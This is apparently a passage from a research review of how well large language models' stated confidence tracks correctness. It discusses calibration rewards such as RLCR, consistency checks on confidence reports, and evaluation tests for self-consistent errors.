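A follow-up by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Four models answered questions and stated their confidence, without knowing that they would later have to stand by each answer or withdraw it. Confidence stated in words such as "likely" predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For token probabilities, the difference was typically only 0.02. After Kumaran removed everything that stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the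 remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting correctness. The experiment did not involve calibration training, which might tie stated confidence more closely to correctness.

### What a calibration reward changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues trained a model with the same reward as RLCR and compared its internals before and after training. The model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They examined the change in three ways.

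The researchers first read the activations behind the confidence number as if each layer were the last, to see which number the model was heading towards. Before training, these readings ended up mostly at high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, they ended up at low numbers for many wrong answers and at less extreme numbers for right ones. The researchers then compared token probabilities before and after training and found that they differed at the confidence digit but hardly anywhere else. Finally, they compared the activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure on which 1 means that two sets of activations have the same geometry. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer. Training a model to write an "uncertain" marker changed the later layers much more, although the parameters changed by a similar amount.

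Guo and colleagues conclude that the reward sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. This is plausible and fits the small effect on accuracy, but none of these measurements shows what the signal represents. The results would probably look much the same if the model had always represented how consistent its answers were and then learned to report it. A better test would be whether the original model's activations separate right from wrong answers among those it repeats every time.

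### Do the reports agree with one another?

Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA for two kinds of consistency. In one test, they kept an answer fixed and had the model write several new analyses of it, each with its own confidence score. The standard deviation of the confidence scores was low for most answers across seven datasets. Averaging the scores improved the Brier score only modestly, since they already differed little.

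The other test used mutually exclusive answers, whose confidences should add up to at most 1. The researchers sampled several responses to a question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer and added up the averages. If a model dates an event to 1961 with an average confidence of 0.6, to 1962 with 0.5 and to 1958 with 0.4, the total of 1.5 is too high.

RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on subjects outside its training, where RLVR's were even further from 1. For models without this training, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to between 1.98 and 3.15, depending on the method, when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. The totals were 1.35 to 2.43 when the prompt presented the same answer as the user's.

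Passing these tests is not evidence of self-knowledge. If a model always outputs a confidence of 0.2, its confidence does not vary between analyses, and its total is at most 1 for up to five answers. If the confidence in each answer equals the share of samples that gave that answer, the total is exactly 1, however many of the answers are wrong. The total also depends partly on the number of distinct answers. A model that never outputs a confidence below 0.3 and gives five different answers has a total of at least 1.5. New subjects probably produce more distinct answers, so evaluators should report the number of answers beside the total.

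### Self-knowledge or a learned shortcut

Some of the best evidence for self-knowledge comes from comparing a model's own activations with those of other models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations for each question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On full test sets, another model's activations generally worked about as well as the model's own. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier using another model's activations could do well just by detecting which questions were hard for all the models.

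Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons on facts, but none on mathematics. This selection may exaggerate the advantage, because one model fails whenever the other succeeds, so any sign that the other model will succeed would mislead a prediction about the first. Still, it is hard to see why the advantage would appear so regularly if neither model's activations held private information about its own success.

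RLCR also offers some support, because on new subjects its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than separate classifiers did. But the classifiers scored RLVR's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the model's own state.

Other models can often predict whether a model will answer correctly just as accurately as the model itself can, which suggests that it relies on a learned shortcut. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. Neither model beat that baseline, so the result is weak evidence about whether Llama has special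 access to its own knowledge.

Their other results are stronger. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.86 after training on that model's record alone, and 0.89 after training on the records of eight models. These skills transferred well to other models but less well to other datasets, as one would expect of patterns learned from past questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise argues that cues in the question inflate some reported success in detecting false answers.

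The two readings are compatible. A model can report how settled its answer is, which is real but limited self-knowledge, and can learn which familiar questions it tends to get wrong. There is much less evidence that it can recognise a settled but wrong answer on a new subject. The rise in Z during RLMF doesn't show whether the model has learned to judge itself, because Z can rise without any improvement in that ability.

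### Tests an evaluator can run

Testing on new subjects requires holding out whole subjects from training. A random split leaves questions similar to the test questions in the training data, and the model's confidence may reflect how often it answered those correctly. The evaluator should also calculate AUROC within each subject, because a model can raise its overall AUROC just by telling easy subjects from hard ones. Plotting the results against distance from the training questions would show whether performance declines gradually or abruptly.

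Repeated errors need a separate test. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original answer. In the models they studied, self-consistent errors did not become rarer as model size increased, although other errors did. The table shows how well several methods distinguished errors from correct answers, giving each method's AUROC range across four models and two datasets.

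| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's activations, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Agreement cannot detect these errors, because the test selects only errors on which the model always agrees with itself. The classifier does better, so the activations contain some sign of error that agreement misses. Other models' activations can also be used to detect these errors. For one model's self-consistent errors on science questions, the AUROC was 0.83 with its own activations, 0.81 with those of a different model with 3 billion parameters, and 0.87 with those of another with 70 billion.

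A stricter test of a trained confidence report would compare repeated errors only with right answers that the model also repeats every time. Agreement would then be nearly equal in both groups, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from something other than agreement. Fifteen samples are rather few for this, since an answer the model gives 90% of the time would still appear in all fifteen about one time in five. With 100 answers in each group, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, so a value of 0.55 would be weak evidence.

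Paraphrases show how much confidence depends on wording. The evaluator should rewrite the question, the answer and the instructions separately, and check whether accuracy changes along with confidence. Rewording the instructions alone can make a large difference. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. With their original prompt, it abstained on only about a third of the questions even at the highest thresholds. Of the 20 paraphrases they tried, 13 raised abstention above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

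A model that judges its confidence only by topic would also stay equally confident when a question is paraphrased, so it helps to also keep the wording and change what the model needs to know. "In which year was this novelist born?" looks much the same for a famous writer and an obscure one, but confidence should fall if the model is less likely to know the answer.

The last test is to train an outside predictor of similar size on the same record of right and wrong answers, and compare its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence. Both should have the same information, and the evaluator should report results separately for the questions on which they disagree. A simple classifier that uses only the question's text shows how well surface features predict correctness. If the outside predictor does equally well, the model's confidence may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

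An outside model can also catch errors that the first model cannot. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, adding a second model's activations to the classifier raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.
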